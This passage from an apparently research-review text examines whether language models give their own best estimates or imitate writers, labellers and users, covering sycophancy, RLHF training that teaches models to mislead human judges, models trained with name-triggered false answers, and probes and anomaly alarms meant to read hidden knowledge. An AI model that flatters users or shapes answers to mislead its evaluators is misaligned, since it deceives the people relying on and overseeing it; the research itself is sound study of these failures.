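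The same flawed answers were useful when Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o critique each one and trained Qwen2.5-7B to produce the critiques. Its average score rose to 48.6 percent, well above the 36.8 percent it reached after training on GPT-4o's own answers. The critiques gave it information that the raw answers lacked, so the method requires a better judge. But a model can train on text full of mistakes without learning to make them, as long as it isn't trained to produce the mistakes.

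*Shape of Thought* (2025) found more tolerance for errors. A two-billion-parameter model was trained on a larger model's worked maths solutions, up to a quarter of which were completely flawed. Its accuracy was about the same as after training on human-written solutions, and 0.05 lower than after training on the larger model's unflawed solutions. From the start, the small model predicted the larger model's solutions better than it predicted human ones, which suggests that familiar writing partly made up for the errors.

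*How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) measured dangerous and misaligned replies as well as quality, and found that much less incorrect data was enough to cause harm. GPT-4o produced significantly more such replies after training on data in which only 10 percent was incorrect. When most of the data was wrong, subtle errors tended to harm the model's behaviour more than obvious ones. In these cases the model learned something broader than particular mistakes. It may have inferred a careless or ill-meaning author and continued to write as that person in other situations. That would be a form of simulation, but the bad data was made for the experiment, so the results don't show which mistakes real labellers would pass on.

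### Describing the judge to the model

If flawed feedback is unavoidable, a developer could tell the model how flawed it is. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* attaches a description of the evaluator to each training example. After training, the developer describes an ideal evaluator who never appeared in the training data and hopes the model will work out what would satisfy that evaluator.

In the first experiment, the experimenters trained an open eight-billion-parameter assistant on political articles written from four viewpoints, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, and named each article's viewpoint in its prompt. They then asked for articles under the new label "UNBIASED", and another model judged whether the assistant treated both sides equally. It did so 64.8 percent of the time, compared with 49.8 percent after training without labels and 49.4 percent after training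 with shuffled labels. Shuffled labels also lengthen the prompts, so prompt length alone doesn't explain why the correct labels helped.

But the same assistant scored 82.0 percent before any of this training, when it also refused more often. By analogy with the gap formula, the labels recovered a little under half of the loss from the biased articles, or 15.0 of 32.2 points. The judging model came from the same family as the model that wrote the training articles, and the paper warns that it may have favoured familiar writing.

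The second experiment used one-digit sums. A user proposed an answer, and a seven-billion-parameter assistant judged whether it was correct. The assistant earned one point for rejecting a wrong answer and s points for accepting one. The value of s represented how easily the evaluator was swayed and varied from 0.5 to 1.5. Accepting a correct answer always earned at least one point, and rejecting one earned nothing.

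If s is equally likely to take any value in that range, its average is 1. A model that doesn't know s then gets the same average reward for accepting a wrong sum as for rejecting it, so it has no reason to stop agreeing with the user. A model that knows s should reject wrong sums whenever s is below 1. After training, the experimenters set the label to 0 percent, which means the evaluator can't be swayed. Accuracy averaged 73.8 percent, compared with 51.5 percent without labels, and wrongful agreement fell from 47.9 to 21.6 percent. These averages combine six runs in which the assistant learned to follow the label and three in which it kept agreeing with users.

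The sums are an easier test than they seem, because roughly half of the training labels described evaluators who already rewarded the truth more. The assistant had therefore practised rejecting wrong sums and only had to continue doing so at a lower setting. It would get no such practice for the patient with the three unusual blood values if every evaluator in training would have preferred treatment A. The political experiment is closer to the patient's case because none of its articles was unbiased, though its four viewpoints lay on both sides of neutral.

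It is also unclear whether describing an ideal evaluator makes the model give its own best estimate or simulate an extremely careful person, since either would get a one-digit sum right.

### Rewarding approval

Ye and colleagues also tested whether preference training still improves on the example answers when the judges are unreliable. They further trained the models that had learned from small models' flawed solutions, this time on a small model's choices between pairs of answers. The models improved little or got worse. The same method worked when the judge always chose the better answer.

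They attribute the failure to the penalty that such training puts on large changes to the model. A weak penalty lets the model exploit the judge's mistakes, while a strong one keeps it from unlearning the mistakes it has copied. They got better results by using the judge's choices to replace bad example answers and then training a new model on the improved set. Human judges given 30 to 60 seconds per comparison were more like the reliable judge than like the small model. For everyday instructions, human approval can therefore correct errors in the examples. It can't be expected to do so when the judges share the error, since the 85 doctors who would write "treatment A" would presumably also prefer that answer.

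Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) argued in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that training on a human approval reward, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), can even teach models to mislead people. Their models answered questions about long passages and wrote programs, and people judged the results within a time limit of roughly three to ten minutes. After training, the models convinced people more often without being right more often. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1 percent on the reading questions and 18.3 percent on the programs.

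They also tried a checkable reward, given only for correct answers and for programs that passed every test. Correctness went up, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading questions, the reward did not depend on the explanations, which were generally unconvincing, and the judges often chose "unsure". Similarly, a model that recommended treatment B and explained it badly might get less approval than one that recommended treatment A fluently.

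Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, reviewed the code behind these results and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they fixed the bugs in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They didn't rerun everything, and a post under the same title says they don't dispute the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. That incentive follows from the reward itself, but how strongly it affects a properly trained model is unknown, and the two percentages above are no longer a good guide.

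A model that maximises approval also goes beyond simulating humans, because it produces whatever would persuade a person, which could be an argument or a program that no person would have written. Test questions built around common human mistakes could miss this entirely, because the model's false answers needn't be ones that people already believe.

### Agreeing with the user

A model may also give the answer that pleases the person asking, which researchers call sycophancy. In 2022 Perez and colleagues gave models questions from users who had first described themselves and their views, and found that larger models more often gave the answer the user would favour. A year later Sharma and colleagues showed that several assistants would abandon correct answers when a user challenged them. They also found that people, and the models trained to predict people's preferences, sometimes chose a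 well-written answer that agreed with the user over a correct one.

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it, because the model had begun to flatter users and endorse doubtful ideas. The company later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the other signals that limited flattery. This is an example of approval changing a model's answers, but it was not a controlled experiment, because the update included other changes.

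More recent tests show that approval can't be the only cause. Canavan and colleagues asked the base version of Llama 3.1 8B to pick the correct one of two solutions to a maths problem. They then added that a professor had given a particular answer, which matched one of the two solutions at random. Accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points with most of their methods for getting a judgement from the model. Changing the punctuation of a solution usually lowered it by less than five. The model had not been trained with human approval as a reward, so it must have learned to follow the professor's answer from text, in which professors are usually right and other people usually agree with them.

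A direct reporter might change its answer too. Suppose a model assigns a 70 percent probability to the first of two solutions being correct, and a 90 percent probability to a professor being right about such a problem. If a professor backs the second solution, the odds on the first become 0.7 × 0.1 to 0.3 × 0.9, a probability of about 21 percent, so switching is the honest response. If the model had started at 99.9 percent, it would still be at about 99 percent. Experiments meant to separate sycophancy from sensible deference should therefore use questions on which the model is almost certain when nobody offers an opinion.

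The one-digit sums in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* meet this condition about as well as any question could. Before the experimenters trained it, the assistant judged only 52.6 percent of the proposed answers correctly and wrongly agreed with users on 47.4 percent. Those figures add up to 100, so apparently all its errors were acceptances of wrong sums. A model of this size can almost certainly add two digits, and uncertainty about arithmetic poorly explains errors that all favour the user. However, the model is small and dates from before 2025.

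*Pigeonholing* (2026) includes newer assistants. It ran each of a set of spatial puzzles 50 times, with and without a mistake in the conversation, and compared the two success rates. For GPT-4.1, the correlation between them after a single mistake by the user was 0.22, which is indistinguishable from zero, so reliably solving a puzzle without the mistake gave the model little protection. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 the correlation was 0.74, so the puzzles it solved most often without the mistake were mostly the ones it solved most often with it. The correlation doesn't measure how much accuracy either model lost, since a model could lose 20 points on every puzzle and still have a correlation of 1.

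The correlations were lower still, at 0.13 and 0.52, when the conversation contained two earlier mistakes by the assistant. There was no user opinion to agree with, so some of what looks like deference to users may be the general tendency to continue from whatever is in the prompt, which also appeared in the experiments with buggy code and wrong labels.

### Writer, labeller or user

"What a human would say" can thus refer to three different people, and a different change to the experiment reveals each of them.

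| Person the model imitates | Change that should alter the answer | Experiments that make this change |
|---|---|---|
| A typical writer of the surrounding text | Different preceding text or a different described author | Buggy examples for Codex, scrambled chess openings |
| The labeller or judge in training | Different labels or a different reward | Burns and colleagues, Ye and colleagues, Wen and colleagues |
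| The user who is asking | A different opinion in the question | Canavan and colleagues, *Pigeonholing*, the sums in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* |

A model can stop imitating one group of people and start imitating another. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) states its finding in its title, and this agrees with the earlier finding that base models reproduce human conversation more closely than instruction-tuned ones. If post-trained models are less like people in general, they have moved away from the typical writer, but this may be towards their own best estimates or towards what the labellers wanted to read.

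Most of the experiments don't distinguish between following the labeller, the raters and the user. When Burns and colleagues added "I think this is correct" to their questions, the sentence expressed a user's opinion and also gave away the labeller's answer, so a student model that repeated it could have been following either one. A better question would have a different answer for each of them. In the medical example, most doctors would write A and the blood values favour B. Suppose also that the raters of the model's training answers consistently preferred a third treatment, C, because it was cheaper, and that the patient writes that a friend did well on a fourth, D. If the experimenter asked about many such patients, the model's replies would indicate which of the four rules it was following. Writing these questions requires knowing what the raters preferred, and only the developers of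 the large commercial assistants know this for their models.

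## Measurements of knowledge inside the model

A model's answers may be predictions of what someone else would say, so researchers have tried to read the model's own estimate from its activations instead. For the patient with the three unusual blood values, they would hope to find a pattern in the activations that means "B is better" even when the model replies A. Researchers have repeatedly found patterns that track which statements are true, but it is much harder to tell whether such a pattern represents what is true or what people believe.

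### Training a probe

At each layer, a language model represents the text so far as a list of numbers, often several thousand of them. The simplest probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the total to a value between 0 and 1:

p(x) = σ(θ · φ(x) + b)

Here φ(x) is the list of activations for the statement x, θ is the list of weights, b is the constant, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z). The researcher runs statements marked true or false through the model and adjusts θ and b until p is close to 1 for the true ones and close to 0 for the false ones. The model doesn't change. The researcher then tests the probe on new statements.

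If a linear probe accurately predicts a piece of information from a model's activations, the activations contain that information in a form that a weighted sum can extract. Karvonen used such a probe to estimate players' skill from a chess model's activations. A model may still not use the information when it answers.

The labels cause a more serious problem, because a probe can learn to copy its labellers just as a model can. If the labellers share a popular misconception, a probe that detects whether most people believe a statement will match more of their labels than one that detects whether the statement is true. If the researcher removes every statement that people get wrong, the two probes match the labels equally well, as the human simulator and the direct reporter did in the SmartVault example.

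### Consistency in place of labels

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to train a probe without labels. They observed that truth is consistent, so if "yes" is the right answer to a clear question, "no" is the wrong one. They expected few other features inside a language model to behave this way.

Their method, contrast-consistent search, takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and writes it out twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". The model processes both versions. The most obvious difference between them is the last word, so the researchers subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for the "No" versions. The probe then gives each version a probability of being true, p(yes) and p(no), and training lowers this loss, averaged over all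 the questions:

loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + [min(p(yes), p(no))]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe that always returned 0.5 would meet this condition without distinguishing true from false, so the second term penalises such outputs by squaring the smaller of the two probabilities. The probe's answer is "yes" if the average of p(yes) and 1 − p(no) is above 0.5. Swapping the two ends of the probe's scale leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss doesn't determine which end means "true". Burns and colleagues scored the probe using whichever direction was more accurate, although they describe a way to choose the direction without labels.

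The researchers tested the probe trained without labels on six models and ten sets of questions, which covered film reviews, news topics, story endings and common sense. They left one model out of the averages because it had trained on nine of the ten sets. Across the other five, the probe was right 71.2 percent of the time on average. The models' direct answers were right 67.2 percent of the time, after an adjustment that made each model choose its two answers equally often. A probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7 percent. The probe trained without labels also depended less on the wording of the prompt than direct answers did.

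So the activations contain usable information that the model's answers don't fully reflect. But on most of these tasks a careful reader would give the correct label, so a probe that predicted a careful reader's answer would score as well as one that detected the truth.

Burns and colleagues also put questions with wrong answers at the start of the prompt to try to make the models imitate the errors. Most models were unaffected. UnifiedQA's direct answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent accuracy, while a probe on the part of the network that processes the question went from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. A probe on the part that writes the answer fell from 81.0 to 73.5 percent, much like the direct answers. Halawi and colleagues similarly found that models shown wrong labels have better answers partway through their computation than at the end. However, Burns and colleagues report that a prefix of correct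 answers had a similar effect, so UnifiedQA may have done worse because the prompt was unfamiliar, not because it was copying mistakes.

### A popular belief is consistent too

Take the question of whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, and suppose that most people believe it does. The loss for several possible probes is easy to work out:

| What the probe reads | p(yes) | p(no) | First term | Second term | Loss |
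|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |
| What most people believe | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |
| An uncertain estimate that leans the right way | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Agreement with any statement | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

If most people believe a statement, most people don't believe its negation, so popular belief satisfies both terms of the loss exactly as well as the truth does. The third row shows a bigger problem for the method. An honest estimate of 30 percent raises the loss because it is uncertain, while a misconception that nearly everyone holds adds almost nothing. On hard questions, good estimates are often uncertain and people are often confident, so the popular answer can have a lower loss than the good estimate.

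Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove more generally that a probe can reach zero loss by following any rule h that assigns 1 or 0 to each question. If p(yes) = h and p(no) = 1 − h, the first term of the loss is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0, and the second term is also zero because one of the two probabilities is zero. The rule could be the truth, popular belief or a separate coin toss for each question. They also prove that, for a slightly corrected version of the loss, any probe can be converted into one that follows any other rule without changing the loss.

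The theorems show that such probes exist, but a simple weighted sum may not be able to express them, and training may not find them. So Farquhar and colleagues tested what training finds. They gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, film reviews that the probe was supposed to sort into positive and negative, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance. Many of the consistency probes instead identified which of the two words was there with 100 percent accuracy. Principal component analysis (PCA) and clustering, two standard ways of finding the main pattern in unlabeled data, also picked out the words.

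The researchers then added an opinion to the prompt instead. They described Alice as an expert whom everybody copies and stated, at random, that she thought the review was positive or negative. The probes' outputs matched Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. An instruction-tuned model showed the same pattern, but the result was equally clear only when the researchers repeated her opinion emphatically. This directly shows that a method meant to find a model's knowledge can return a person's view, although the view here was an opinion stated in the prompt rather than a popular belief.

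Farquhar and colleagues point out that this result, too, has a simpler explanation. The prompt contains Alice's answer, "positive" or "negative", followed by the answer being tested, so the probe may only detect whether the two words match. Their next experiment largely avoids this problem by never stating Alice's view of the text in question. The model had to sort short texts by topic, and worked examples showed that Alice always answers wrongly about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the consistency probes then gave her wrong answer about companies while staying accurate on other topics. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting values. PCA and clustering still gave the correct topic.

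They also used TruthfulQA, where popular belief differs from the truth. With a plain prompt, the probes that used no labels did poorly. They improved when the prompt asked for a literal reading and careful research, whether or not it attributed these to a Professor Smith. Such instructions shouldn't affect a probe that reads the model's own knowledge, but they should affect one that reads what the current author thinks, since a careful professor and the writer of a casual web page would disagree about whether breaking a mirror brings bad luck. However, the improvement was less systematic in the other two models, and a prompt that asks for careful answers might also lead a model to work out more of the truth.

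Burns suggested that a model would contain only a few features that look like truth, so researchers could list them and pick the right one. Farquhar and colleagues expect many, because representing what various political groups, cultures and famous people believe would help a model predict internet text. A list would help with known misconceptions, because a few questions with established answers would eliminate the feature for superstition. It would help much less with the patient, because a feature for "what the best-informed doctors believe" would pass every check that doctors could devise.

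### Alice is right and Bob is wrong

To measure whether a probe can find the right answer while a model gives the wrong one, a researcher needs a model that certainly has both. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) created such models in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained eight open models, with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 sets of questions. The training answers were correct when the prompt contained the name Alice, and followed a particular mistaken rule when it contained the name Bob. For example, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high, and takes a region's largest city to be its capital. Some prompts ask outright whether Bob thinks a statement is true, so the trained model in effect simulates one human with peculiar beliefs.

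The researchers trained probes only on prompts with Alice and tested them on prompts with Bob. They scored each probe by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen true example above a randomly chosen false one, where 0.5 is guessing. As in the weak-to-strong experiments, they reported the share of a gap recovered. The gap ran from the score of a probe trained on Bob's answers up to the score of a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts.

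The best method recovered 89 percent of the gap. It was an ordinary labelled probe that read the activations for both versions of each question, the one ending in the true answer word and the one ending in the false one. In a harder test, the probes trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and then faced the hardest quarter of Bob's:

| Probe | Training material | Share of gap recovered |
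|---|---|---|
| Labelled, both versions of each question | Alice's easy questions | 75% |
| Consistency | Alice's easy questions | 54% |
| Consistency | All questions, Alice's and Bob's | 15% |

The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.79, compared with a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87. The consistency method was supposed to benefit from unlabelled data, but it performed much worse when given more. The additional data probably contained other strong patterns, such as which character the prompt named, though Mallen and colleagues don't establish the cause.

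Probes on middle layers usually followed the truth whatever the model answered, while some on later layers followed the model's answer. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer that had at least 95 percent of the best layer's advantage over guessing. They also compared the results with probes that had random weights. Some of these did reasonably well once a few labels had fixed which end of the probe's scale meant "true", which is a reason to be wary of any probe that only modestly beats chance.

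These are the clearest results in which a probe finds a correct answer that the model doesn't give. But the correct answer is easier to find behind a planted error than it would be behind a natural one. In the same training that planted the errors, the models learned to answer the same kinds of question correctly whenever Alice appeared, so a single name switched them between the two rules. No such switch is known for a popular misconception, which a model may have seen in thousands of documents and which may never have competed with a correct answer the model had learned.

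The training was also shallow, since in most of the experiments the researchers adjusted only a small add-on to each model. When they retrained all the parameters, the share recovered by the best probe in the harder test fell from 76 to 69 percent, averaged over every model except the largest. That drop is modest, but a misconception learned throughout pretraining could be embedded even more deeply.

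Bob's mistakes are also unlike most people's. Nobody else thinks a sum is correct when its first digit is one too high, so Alice's answer is both the truth and what any other person would say. A probe that recovers it has separated the truth from Bob's belief but not from human belief in general. The question about capitals is closest to a natural mistake, since people do confuse a region's largest city with its capital. But the models barely learned Bob's rule on that set. The floor was 0.89 and the ceiling 0.93, which left almost no gap to recover.

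Mallen and colleagues also built an alarm that doesn't require the right answers. They recorded how probes at all layers responded to Alice's easy questions and measured how far each new response lay from that normal pattern. The alarm distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95. It works because the model departs from its usual procedure when Bob is in the prompt. It would miss a model that always predicts what a person would say, because that procedure would be the normal one.

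### Facts a model can rank but doesn't say

*Inside-Out* looks for hidden knowledge that nobody planted in the model. A model has such knowledge when its internal computation ranks candidate answers better than its output probabilities do. Suppose, as an invented example, that a question has two acceptable answers and five wrong ones, which makes ten pairs of a right and a wrong answer. If an internal score ranks the right answer higher in all ten pairs, and no score based on the output probabilities does so in more than six, the model knows more about this fact than it expresses. Ranking many answers is a fairer test than judging a single reply, which might be a slip.

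*Inside-Out* consistently found such a gap, though its size varied. In the most extreme case, the internal score ranked the answers perfectly, but the model was very unlikely to produce the correct one even once in repeated attempts. Drawing many answers and keeping the best one would rarely help with such a question, and neither would the majority vote that improved the chess models, because the correct answer almost never comes up.

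This is good evidence of latent knowledge, but it suggests a human simulator only if the model's wrong answers are also the ones people give. An obscure fact may have no popular wrong answer, and a model that can't produce the right one may just have a problem with recall. The comparison could test for the influence of human belief if the wrong candidates included a common misconception. If the truth had a higher internal score than the misconception but a lower output probability, the model would be favouring the human answer over a better one that it encodes.

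### Labels that predict each other

A model can also label questions for itself. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) search for a set of true and false labels that don't contradict one another, where each label is what the model would expect after seeing the others. They then train the model on those labels. Canavan and colleagues report that this matched training on correct labels when the training sets were small, and that a procedure that uses less compute finds labels of similar accuracy. In that procedure, the model labels some examples, those labels go into the prompt while it labels more, and the process repeats.

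Matching correct labels without using any is impressive, and it shows that a model can often bring out for itself what a teacher would have had to supply. But shared misconceptions can also be mutually predictable. Suppose 60 percent of the writers in the training text believe that breaking a mirror brings bad luck, that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, and that coughing stops a heart attack, while the other 40 percent believe none of these. A model that predicts this text well will predict a third "true" after two labels of "true", and a third "false" after two labels of "false". Each label in either set is fully predictable from the other two, and the set that calls all three misconceptions true has the higher probability, 0.6 against 0.4.

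The method probably corrects scattered errors, as a vote would, because they don't help to predict one another, but it may keep shared errors. One could test this by comparing its labels with those of ordinary human labellers on only the questions that most of the humans got wrong.

### The 2026 stress tests

*Three Concrete Challenges*, the paper in which Canavan and colleagues had a professor endorse answers to maths problems, tests whether methods like these still work on less convenient data. It covers the consistency probe, PCA probes, the form of self-labelling that needs less compute, and probes trained on labelled easy questions in the hope that they carry over to hard ones. The easy questions were statements about which of two numbers is larger. All the models were base versions of Llama 3.1, with 8 or 70 billion parameters, and they had to judge each statement without reasoning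 step by step.

The professor's answer reduced most methods' accuracy far more than altered punctuation did. Changing the tense of a solution reduced it the least, usually by less than two percentage points. Canavan and colleagues infer that the methods follow whichever feature is most prominent in the activations, and that a stated opinion is more prominent than punctuation.

The result was starker for political claims from the fact-checking website PolitiFact, which had two unrelated labels, one for accuracy and one for political leaning. When the question in the prompt was whether a statement was left-wing, every method matched the leaning labels better than the accuracy labels, as it should have. When the question was whether the statement was factually correct, nearly all the methods still matched the leaning labels better. The only exceptions combined many PCA probes.

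A prominent feature can also crowd out properties other than truth, as a test on online comments showed. The prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, but every method except self-labelling tracked toxicity at least about as well as explicitness. The explicitness labels count as the right answer here, so the methods failed by tracking a property the prompt didn't ask about, which has nothing to do with the model's grasp of reality.

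Canavan and colleagues also varied the mix of training examples. A developer who wants to detect malicious computer commands will mostly have harmless ones. When at least 99 percent of the training sequences were harmless, only the probe trained on number comparisons, which doesn't use those sequences, exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. It reached 0.87 in the larger model but 0.67 in the smaller one. On maths solutions, the consistency and PCA probes did clearly worse after training only on correct solutions. After training only on incorrect ones, they did at least as well as after training on a balanced set. This surprised the researchers, because subtracting the averages should then have removed most of the information about truth.

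The last test mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method would give extreme scores to the maths and middling scores to the opinions. The measure was

relative confidence = ½ Var(G) / Var(X)

where G is the set of scores for the maths and X is an equal mixture of the maths and political scores. If the average score is the same for both, and the maths scores have a variance of 4 and the political ones a variance of 1, the result is 2 / 2.5, or 80 percent. If the two sets of scores look alike, it is 50 percent. Some methods ranked the maths solutions well, with an AUROC above 0.8 in the 70-billion-parameter model, but none that went without labels for the task reached 60 percent. They were about as sure of political opinions as of arithmetic.

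No method was reliable across the tests. Combining probes helped with some distractions, as did mixing the consistency loss with labelled easy questions, but neither solved the problem. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that the original method removes the most prominent difference between the "Yes" and "No" versions and relies on the unstated assumption that the next most prominent one is knowledge. It proposes sorting the activations into clusters and normalising each one separately, to remove any distraction shared within a cluster. When Canavan and colleagues tried this with the professor's opinion as the distraction, accuracy hardly improved.

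These tests used models from 2024 and no further training of the model itself, so they are weak evidence of how a current assistant would do after being trained on its own labels. They also didn't test popular belief. Canavan and colleagues list human beliefs among the features that might outweigh truth, but their closest test uses one professor, whose answer is right half the time. A belief found throughout the training text could be more or less prominent than the professor's answer. If a method picked up popular belief instead of truth, developers would find it hard to notice in use, because they need such methods most where nobody has the correct answers to check them against.

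### Tools that need the answer

A newer system shows how easily a readout can appear to solve the problem. In *MechELK*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) use a sparse autoencoder, a tool that represents each list of activations as a combination of a few recognisable features from a large set. They look for the features that differ most between a prompt ending in the correct answer and prompts ending in wrong ones, and keep those that make the model more likely to give the correct answer when strengthened. They then strengthen these features and record the model's reply. They report an average accuracy of 84.7 percent, compared with 78.5 percent for the consistency method.

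The procedure takes the correct answer as an input for every question, including the ones on which it is scored. It selects features because they push the model towards that answer, so using them will push the model there. If someone supplied the popular misconception as the correct answer, the same steps might well find features that produce the misconception. The method therefore can't separate truth from human belief, and nobody could use it to learn an answer they didn't already have. The six results that Park and colleagues list for their method average 83.4 percent, and those for the consistency method average 74.0 percent, but they state different averages for both. They also credit the consistency method to Mallen and colleagues, who only tested it.

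Another approach is to train a second language model, sometimes called an activation oracle, to take activations as input and answer questions about them in words. Its fluent answers make it more convenient than a probe, but it is similar to the part of the SmartVault that answers questions. If the oracle trains only on questions that people can answer, the direct reporter and the human simulator again do equally well in training.

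### What counts as a model's belief

Some of the disagreement is about what these methods detect. Levinstein and Herrmann found in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that the consistency method sometimes learns features unrelated to truth. Farquhar and colleagues summarise the paper's argument as saying that the consistency of knowledge can't by itself guarantee that a probe has identified the truth. Adding more rules of logic to the loss wouldn't fix this, because a set of false beliefs can obey all of them, and so can a model's representation of someone else's beliefs.

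Farquhar and colleagues set aside the question of whether a language model believes anything and look for whatever in the model makes its predictions correct. This standard is good enough for the patient. If the model correctly predicts the blood values after treatment A, whatever produces those predictions is worth reading, even if "belief" is the wrong word for it. But more than one feature can meet this standard. A model can also correctly predict what doctors will write, and it does so using a representation of what doctors believe.

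Labelled probes have this problem too. Farquhar and colleagues found that these probes worked well in all their experiments, but note that there is no well-defined way to label what a model knows, as opposed to what we know or think it knows. Burns and colleagues add that a probe can find whether a statement is true only if the model actually evaluates the statement while reading it, not merely if it could. A model that would work out the right treatment if asked to forecast recoveries may never do so when predicting a doctor's letter. A probe would then find nothing, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that the model didn't know the right treatment.

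Changing a feature and observing the effect, as Budding recommends, gives better evidence than reading it. Mallen and colleagues found that some kinds of probe identify directions in the activations that affect the model's answers far more than the directions other probes identify. But a feature that changes the answer may not be the model's own belief. A human simulator's answer depends on its representation of what a person believes, so this test would select that representation instead.

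So the experimenter has to measure something other than the answer. In the medical example, one feature might represent that B is better and another that the doctor thinks A is better. Overwriting the feature for the doctor's opinion should change the letter the model predicts the doctor will write, but not the blood values it predicts after treatment A. Overwriting the feature for B being better should change those blood values. If the model's recommendation also changes, it comes at least partly from the model's own estimate. If the blood values change but the recommendation stays at A, the model has a better estimate that its advice doesn't use.

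## Comparisons of what models say with what they do and what turns out true

Overwriting a feature requires access to a model's activations, which outsiders don't have for the leading commercial assistants. But anyone who can send prompts can ask for a probability in one conversation, ask for a decision in another, and compare both with what turns out to be true.

### Choices that contain more than the stated probability

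In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) made this comparison on four medical tasks. Two used real data on heart disease and diabetes. The other two, about children with fever or persistent crying, used invented patients drawn from probability networks that a specialist had built. The models were GPT-5 (with high and with minimal reasoning), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. Each model read a patient's details and gave the probability that the patient had the condition. In a separate conversation, it read the same details and diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or declined to decide.

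Let p be the stated probability, a the action, and θ the truth, which is 1 if the patient has the condition. If p includes everything relevant that the model uses, the action should add nothing:

P(θ = 1 | p, a) = P(θ = 1 | p)

Suppose a model gives each of 200 patients a 30 percent chance of having a condition, then diagnoses it in 50 of them and rules it out in the other 150. If 30 percent of each group turn out to have the condition, the model's diagnoses used no information about it beyond the stated probability. If instead 60 percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second have it, the model distinguished between patients to whom it had given the same probability, so it used information that it didn't report. The experimenter can draw either conclusion without knowing how heavily the model weighs a missed diagnosis against a false alarm.

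All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test, though mostly by a small margin. Yamin and colleagues trained a separate program to predict the truth from the language model's stated probability, then also gave it the model's action. Adding the action reduced the program's squared error by an average of 5 to 6 percent for DeepSeek R1 and both versions of GPT-5, and by 15 percent for Llama. The heart disease task had the largest average reduction, at 16 percent.

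A second test checked whether choices shift towards actions that suit a sick patient as the stated probability of illness rises. Nine combinations clearly passed, six gave results too weak to show a steady rise, and Llama failed on the fever task.

If a model's choice reflects more of the truth than the probability it states, that is a sign of latent knowledge. The model could be simulating a doctor when it gives a number and using its own estimate when it acts. But real doctors sometimes act on a hunch that they wouldn't put into a number, so an accurate simulation of a doctor could show the same gap.

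A consistent human simulator would pass this test. For the patient with the three unusual blood values, it might put the chance of recovery at 70 percent with A and 60 percent with B, as a doctor would, and then choose A. The choice follows from those estimates, so it provides no further information. Yamin and colleagues say that passing is closer to failing to disprove the stated belief than to proving it, and that a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could also pass.

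### One number behind sixteen answers

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, which shares an author with that paper, tests whether a single hidden number can explain all 16 of a model's outputs about a case. The cases come from screening for kidney disease, predicting the results of social science experiments, and Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf. The nine models range from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra.

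The method gives each case a number z between 0 and 1, which stands for the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision j, it assumes

logit P(yes | z) = α_j + β_j × logit(z)

where logit(z) = ln(z / (1 − z)) and β_j is positive. The researchers estimate α_j and β_j from one set of cases. On new cases, they infer z from some of the model's answers and use it to predict the others.

Suppose the prompt tells the model to recommend screening if the probability of disease is at least 20 percent. A model that follows this instruction should be equally likely to say yes or no at z = 0.2, which requires α_j / β_j to be 1.39. If β_j is 3, the model recommends screening 83 percent of the time at z = 0.3 and 8 percent of the time at z = 0.1. A larger β_j makes the switch from no to yes around z = 0.2 sharper.

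For the most capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly about 80 to 95 percent of the time. Weaker models were much less predictable. They also treated equivalent instructions differently, and often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to take the same action under a stated threshold. This difference largely disappeared in the strongest models.

The researchers then predicted the other 15 outputs from the stated probability alone. For the best models, these predictions were over 90 percent as good as predictions from a belief inferred from all the other answers, counting only performance above guessing. For example, if the full set of answers orders 90 percent of pairs correctly and the single probability orders 87 percent, the figure is (0.87 − 0.5) / (0.90 − 0.5), or about 93 percent. So, at least in these tasks, asking a strong model for a probability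 reveals most of what its decisions depend on.

The stated probability sets the scale of z. But if all 16 outputs come from a simulated doctor, z measures what that doctor believes, which may differ from the model's own estimate of the truth. The simulated doctor may even fit the formula better than a real one, who gets tired and forgets earlier answers.

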